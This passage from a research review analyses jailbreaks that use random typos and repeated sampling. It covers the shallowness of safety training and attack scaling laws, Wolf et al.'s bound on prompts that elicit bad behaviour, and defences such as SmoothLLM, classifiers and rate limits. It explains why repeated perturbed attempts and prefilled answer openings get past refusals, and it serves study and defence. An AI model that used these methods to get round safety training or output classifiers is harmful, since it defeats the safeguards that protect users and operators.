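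### Why training concentrates on the opening, and attempts to change that

Recent theory offers a reason why safety training would mainly affect the start of an answer. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that scores complete answers for harm. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of such training.) Write $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ for the score of an answer $y$, and $h_t$ for the score one would expect after seeing only the first $t$ tokens. The gradient, which tells the training process how to adjust the model's weights $\theta$, is then

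$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The covariance for token $t$ depends on whether the choice of that token changes the expected harm. Once an answer has opened with "I cannot", the later words usually make little difference to the harm, so the covariance is close to zero and training barely adjusts them. If the first $k$ tokens completely determine the expected harm, the gradient for every later token is exactly zero. Real answers sometimes turn harmful halfway through, but the gradient is still weak when the opening nearly determines the harm.

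The proof covers one prompt at a time. Young points out that a model's safety training could therefore be deep on the prompts it was trained on and shallow on new ones. Typos might then make a familiar request look new, leaving only the opening words of the reply to stop a harmful answer.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Even before safety training, a language model tends to continue an answer in the way it began. They measured this on two Llama models with 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. After the first few tokens of either answer, the probability the models gave to its next token rose sharply. The later words of a refusal are therefore already easy for the model to predict, so training on them teaches it little. The formal result assumes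 probabilities close to 1, but the measured ones were nearer 0.5, so the experiment supports only an approximate version of the result.

If this is right, developers have to train models specifically to recover after starting a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues did this by training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which made models more robust to several attacks, including repeated sampling. It could plausibly help with typos too, because a model that started to comply with a misspelt request might still stop partway.

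But this training has limits. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that models trained this way still had harmful continuations among their 20 most likely next tokens, though with lower probabilities. The paper instead proposes training models to pay less attention to a harmful opening, which improved safety scores by up to 4.7 times under an attack that exploits those continuations.

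Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) address mismatched generalisation more directly in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. They argue that rewording a request can move it across the boundary a model has learned between safe and unsafe requests, even when a person would consider it equally harmful. They used 251,334 human moral judgements to train models to form similar internal representations of actions that people judge alike. On Qwen3 8B, this lowered the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 26.2% to 14.7%. Training the model to state the same judgements in words raised the success rate by 11.4 percentage points.

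The comparison is weaker evidence against ordinary safety training than it may seem, because the model that learned to state moral judgements was not being trained to refuse. Training on shuffled judgements, as a control, also produced about a fifth of the improvement on Qwen3 8B and nearly half on the 14B version, so some of the benefit did not depend on the moral content. The new method also made the Qwen3 models refuse more harmless requests. Still, the improvement extended to most of the 27 attack methods in a separate test, which is the kind of generalisation that the typo experiment suggests is missing. There seem to be no published tests of any of these training methods against random typos.

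### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the original experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, either. Researchers still study typos, but *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* measured reasoning, and *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) used typos as a comparison in tests of knowledge, maths and coding. Typos could affect refusals quite differently.

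*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest related evidence, having tested 32 open models released between September 2023 and December 2025. Adding text that encouraged compliance to the end of the prompt raised the rate of unsafe responses by only 3 to 5 points on average. Similar text at the start of the model's answer raised it by 35 to 41 points. Refusals in these models therefore still depended heavily on the opening of the answer, as Qi and colleagues had found in older models. The added text was readable English, so its small effect at the end of the prompt is weak evidence about the effect of typos.

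Hughes and colleagues found that random changes also worked on o1, an early reasoning model. Reasoning models write out intermediate thoughts before answering. This might make them more resistant to typos, because they often restate the request in correctly spelt words first, which could bring it back to a form that safety training covered. But reasoning does not reliably improve refusals in general. Li and colleagues compared four models with reasoning on and off, using SORRY-Bench prompts. The average rate of unsafe responses was 9.3% with reasoning off. With it on, 10.8% of final answers were unsafe, or 16.3% of responses when unsafe intermediate thoughts also counted.

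## Does the result support a fundamental limit on robustness?

Nearly every model that Vega and colleagues tested complied more often after random changes to the prompt, even though several companies had trained them. These experiments on particular models do not prove that all safety training must fail, because a fundamental limit would also have to apply to models that nobody has built yet. Such a limit would need a separate argument, and the main candidates concern repeated attempts, specially chosen prompts and errors under random noise.

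### Will enough attempts always succeed?

Suppose that each attempt at a prompt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the per-attempt rate. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is then

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is about 40% after 25 attempts and 87% after 100. For any rate above zero, this chance approaches 100% as attempts increase. But some prompts might have a rate of zero, so failure may not be inevitable for every prompt. The table compares a set of prompts that all have a rate of 2% with a set in which half have a rate of 4% and the other half have a rate of zero.

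| Attempts per prompt | Success rate if every prompt has a rate of 2% (%) | Success rate if half have 4% and half have zero (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 40 | 32 |
| 100 | 87 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

After 25 attempts per prompt, the two sets are only eight points apart. With more attempts, the first set approaches 100%, while the second never passes 50%.

No finite test can show that a success rate is zero. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the success rate could still plausibly be as high as $3/n$, roughly the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 10,000 failures, this upper bound is 0.03%, and at that rate another 10,000 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time.

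Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Under pure temperature sampling, a model gives every token some probability, so a compliant answer always has a non-zero chance. But that chance could be one in $10^{30}$, which is too small for any attacker to notice. Many services also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which can make the chance exactly zero. Under greedy decoding, there are only finitely many ways to change ten characters of a prompt, and a model could in principle refuse every resulting prompt. In practice, robustness depends on how low the success rates are for the hardest prompts. Researchers have tried to infer these rates from how success grows with the number of attempts.

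Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to their results. Writing $S(N)$ for the success rate after $N$ attempts per request, their curve is

$$-\log S(N) = aN^{-b},$$

which approaches 100% whenever $b$ is positive. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points for text prompts. By then the measured rate was 89% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the method may eventually work on any request, but they add that someone would have to confirm this with far more attempts.

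A power law can arise simply because some prompts are harder than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that per-attempt rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. If its parameters are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the share of prompts without a success after many attempts is approximately

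$$1-S(N) \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. A small $\alpha$ means that many prompts have rates close to zero, so the remaining failures disappear slowly.

Using 100 attempts per prompt, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points. The error was 12.04 points for a simpler method, which assumes that each prompt's true success rate equals its observed rate. The simpler method therefore predicts that a prompt with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed, but many of those prompts later did. For random character changes on GPT-4.1 mini, for example, it predicted a success rate of 77%, while the measured rate was 93%.

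Many prompts that never succeeded in 100 attempts did have some chance of success. This doesn't show that every prompt does, because a Beta distribution assumes that no prompt has exactly zero chance and so guarantees 100% success with enough attempts. The labels also came from automatic judges, whose false positives could eventually make every prompt look like a success.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, use a more general curve:

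$$1-S(N) \approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}.$$

$\mu$ depends on the safest prompts. If some are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and the share of failures falls as a power law. If every prompt has at least some fixed chance of an unsafe answer, $\mu$ is positive and the share falls exponentially, which is much faster. Halder and colleagues found power laws for prompts without added text. Adversarial text optimised by an algorithm produced the exponential pattern in Llama 3.2 3B, but not in a stronger OpenAI model. Random typos are not optimised, so these results give little reason to expect an exponential pattern for them.

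The same formula also allows for a ceiling on the share of failures. If both $\mu$ and $\nu$ are zero, the share stays at $C$ however many attempts are made. This is the case for the second set of prompts in the table, where $C$ is one half.

Biroli disputes both the fixed power law and the exponential crossover. In experiments on two Qwen models, mostly with noise added to embeddings, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after hundreds. Biroli explains this by assuming that the logarithms of the per-attempt rates are roughly normally distributed, which makes failures disappear faster than under any fixed power law. The exponential pattern could come from the limited number of prompts. Once only the hardest prompt is left, the result depends on that prompt alone. If its per-attempt rate is $p$, its chance of surviving $N$ attempts is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially.

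Biroli fitted this model to 100 attempts and predicted the results for up to 10,000 attempts more accurately than the Beta distribution did. But under the stricter sets of labels, up to 43 of the 400 prompts had no successful attempts. The model assumes that these prompts have very low success rates, but rates of zero would fit the data just as well.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes another curve, a saturating exponential, for how attack success grows with the attacker's computing resources. This curve levels off, possibly below 100%. Curves that match over the measured range can therefore have very different limits, so good forecasts at 10,000 attempts are not evidence that every prompt must eventually succeed.

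### Does some prompt always bring out bad behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove something closer to a real limit. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some kind of behaviour, such as politeness. It then treats the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

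$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+ .$$

The weight $\alpha$ of the bad part can be tiny but must be above zero. After any prompt, the expected score of the bad part must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$. The two parts must also remain distinguishable, meaning that in text drawn from the bad part, each further sentence favours $P_-$ over $P_+$ by more than $\beta$ on average, measured by the log of their probability ratio.

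Under these assumptions, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. Its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

The proof relies on Bayes' rule. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the bad part against the good part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)} .$$

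Each sentence that is typical of the bad part multiplies these odds by about $e^{\beta}$. If $\alpha$ is a thousand times smaller, the prompt therefore needs only about $6.9/\beta$ more of these sentences.

Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20 for Llama models. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these values give a length of one to seven sentences. The estimates are rough because nobody knows how to extract the bad part of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues instead used a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly.

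Random typos work differently from the prompts in the theorem, which succeed because their content is much more probable under the bad part than under the good part. Ten random characters have no such content, and there is no obvious reason why they should be much more probable under one part than the other. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version for random prompts, but those prompts are whole sentences drawn at random from the bad part.

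The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the theorem. A model could meet all the theorem's assumptions and still refuse every misspelt version of a request, because the prompt that works might be several carefully chosen sentences long. The measured success rates would still hold if those assumptions were false, so the experiment doesn't depend on the theorem either.

The theorem's assumptions may well be false for some models. The mixture is a weak assumption, since one can split any distribution into a better and a worse part. The assumption that the worse part stays bad and distinguishable after every prompt is much stronger. The theorem also doesn't cover training that removes a behaviour completely, and Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model.

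### Do errors under noise imply errors nearby?

The closest mathematical match to the typo experiment comes from research on image classifiers. These models make mistakes on images with random noise and on adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to fool them. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the two problems are closely linked.

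Take an image and add Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose that the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of these noisy images wrong, with $\mu$ below one half. The median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is then at most

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1%, this is $2.33\sigma$. The result holds for every possible classifier, because it follows from a geometric property of Gaussian noise (the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality).

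In a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ typically moves the image a distance of 5.54. If 1% of the noisy images cause errors, at least half of them lie within 0.23 of an error, less than a twentieth of that distance. Ford and colleagues tested five classifiers, and the nearest errors they could find were almost as far away as the inequality allows. Given their error rates under noise, the classifiers could have been only slightly more robust to small deliberate changes.

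This inequality limits robustness only for a classifier that makes errors under noise. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a family of results that start from ordinary errors in this way, and contrasts them with one that also applies to classifiers without such errors.

Random typos produce some compliant answers, but the same reasoning does not show that much smaller deliberate changes would too, because text is discrete. A pixel value can shift by a hundredth of its range, whereas the smallest possible edit to a prompt replaces, inserts or deletes a whole character. Random noise on an image is large in total because it consists of thousands of small shifts, which leaves room for much closer errors. A random augmentation of a 200-character prompt changes only ten characters, which leaves little room for a much smaller edit.

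Similar inequalities exist for discrete changes, but they are weak at this scale. Suppose that noise replaces each of $n$ characters independently, and that a share $\mu$ of the resulting prompts lead to compliance. McDiarmid's inequality implies that a noisy prompt differs from the nearest one that leads to compliance in at most $\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\mu}}$ characters on average. For 200 characters and a share of 1%, this is about 21. Two noisy prompts with ten replaced characters each differ in at most 20 places, so the bound adds no information. A sharper inequality might do better, but it could hardly reproduce the large gap found in images.

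The Gaussian result applies to noise in a model's embeddings, at least under greedy decoding, where each input leads to a single answer. But the nearby point that causes compliance may not correspond to any text, so an attacker who can only type prompts may be unable to reach it. Ford and colleagues also assume that noise leaves an image's correct label unchanged, but typos can change what a request means, and the contested SORRY-Bench prompts have no agreed correct label.

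### Would a limit on the model also limit the system around it?

Even a proven limit on a model's answers would not automatically apply to a service built around the model. An operator can check prompts and answers, compare several answers, or stop a user from trying again. Wolf and colleagues show that one such measure, sampling $n$ answers and returning the best-behaved one, adds only $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. But their theorem assumes that the system always returns one of the answers, and a real service can withhold them all.

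Random changes can also be used in a defence. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed running the model on several randomly altered copies of each prompt, labelling each answer as compliant or not, and returning an answer that agrees with the majority. Vega and colleagues point out that this vote uses the same formula as their own definition of success. With 25 answers, an attacker succeeds if at least one is compliant, while the vote returns a compliant answer only if at least 13 are.

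This makes an enormous difference. If each copy of a prompt independently has a 10% chance of getting a compliant answer, at least one of 25 copies will get one 93% of the time. The chance that a majority will is

$$\sum_{i=13}^{25}\binom{25}{i}(0.1)^i(0.9)^{25-i}\approx 1.6\times10^{-7},$$

or less than one in a million. Even 25 separate attempts against the defended system would succeed only about four times in a million, provided that none of the attacker's versions has a much higher rate.

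Voting fails when most of the copies get compliant answers. By the same arithmetic, if 60% of them do, a majority complies 85% of the time, which is worse than using a single answer. Voting therefore cannot help with requests that the model usually answers anyway, or with a rewording that still works after a few typos.

Robey and colleagues designed the defence for a different kind of attack, in which an algorithm searches for a string of characters that overcomes refusals. Such strings usually stop working when a few of their characters change. With more than six copies, the defence cut the success rate of one such attack on Vicuna from 98% to below 1%. On Vicuna and GPT-4, it only halved the success rate of an attack that rewords requests in ordinary language.

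It also takes more computation, since the model must answer 20 prompts instead of one when 20 copies are used. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable and proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning instead. Robey and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy with a variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no problem.

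SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee assumes that an attack string always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that the attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. For one attack on Llama 2, their fitted curve levels off at about 1.3% rather than zero. They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after $k$ changes. Their guarantee is more realistic, but it depends on measurements of particular attacks and would not cover an unfamiliar one.

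Classifiers that screen prompts and answers are a more direct defence. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that such classifiers cut the success rate of a set of synthetic jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Typos might mislead a classifier that reads the prompt, but they are less likely to mislead one that reads the answer, because the model usually spells its answers correctly.

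Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 2% of attempts and a classifier misses one in twenty of those answers. The combined rate is 0.1%, which lowers the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts from 40% to 2.5%. After 1,000 attempts the chance would still be 63%, so a classifier works best with a limit on repeated attempts. Thousands of garbled versions of the same request should be easy to notice, and an operator can suspend the account that sends them. A determined attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts, but that takes more money and effort.

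The wide differences that FAR.AI found between leading models' safeguards also suggest that developers' choices matter more at present than any universal limit.

None of these measures protects an open model, and all but one of the models in the original study were open. People who run such a model themselves can leave out the classifiers and make as many attempts as they like. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so even perfect robustness to typos would give only limited protection.
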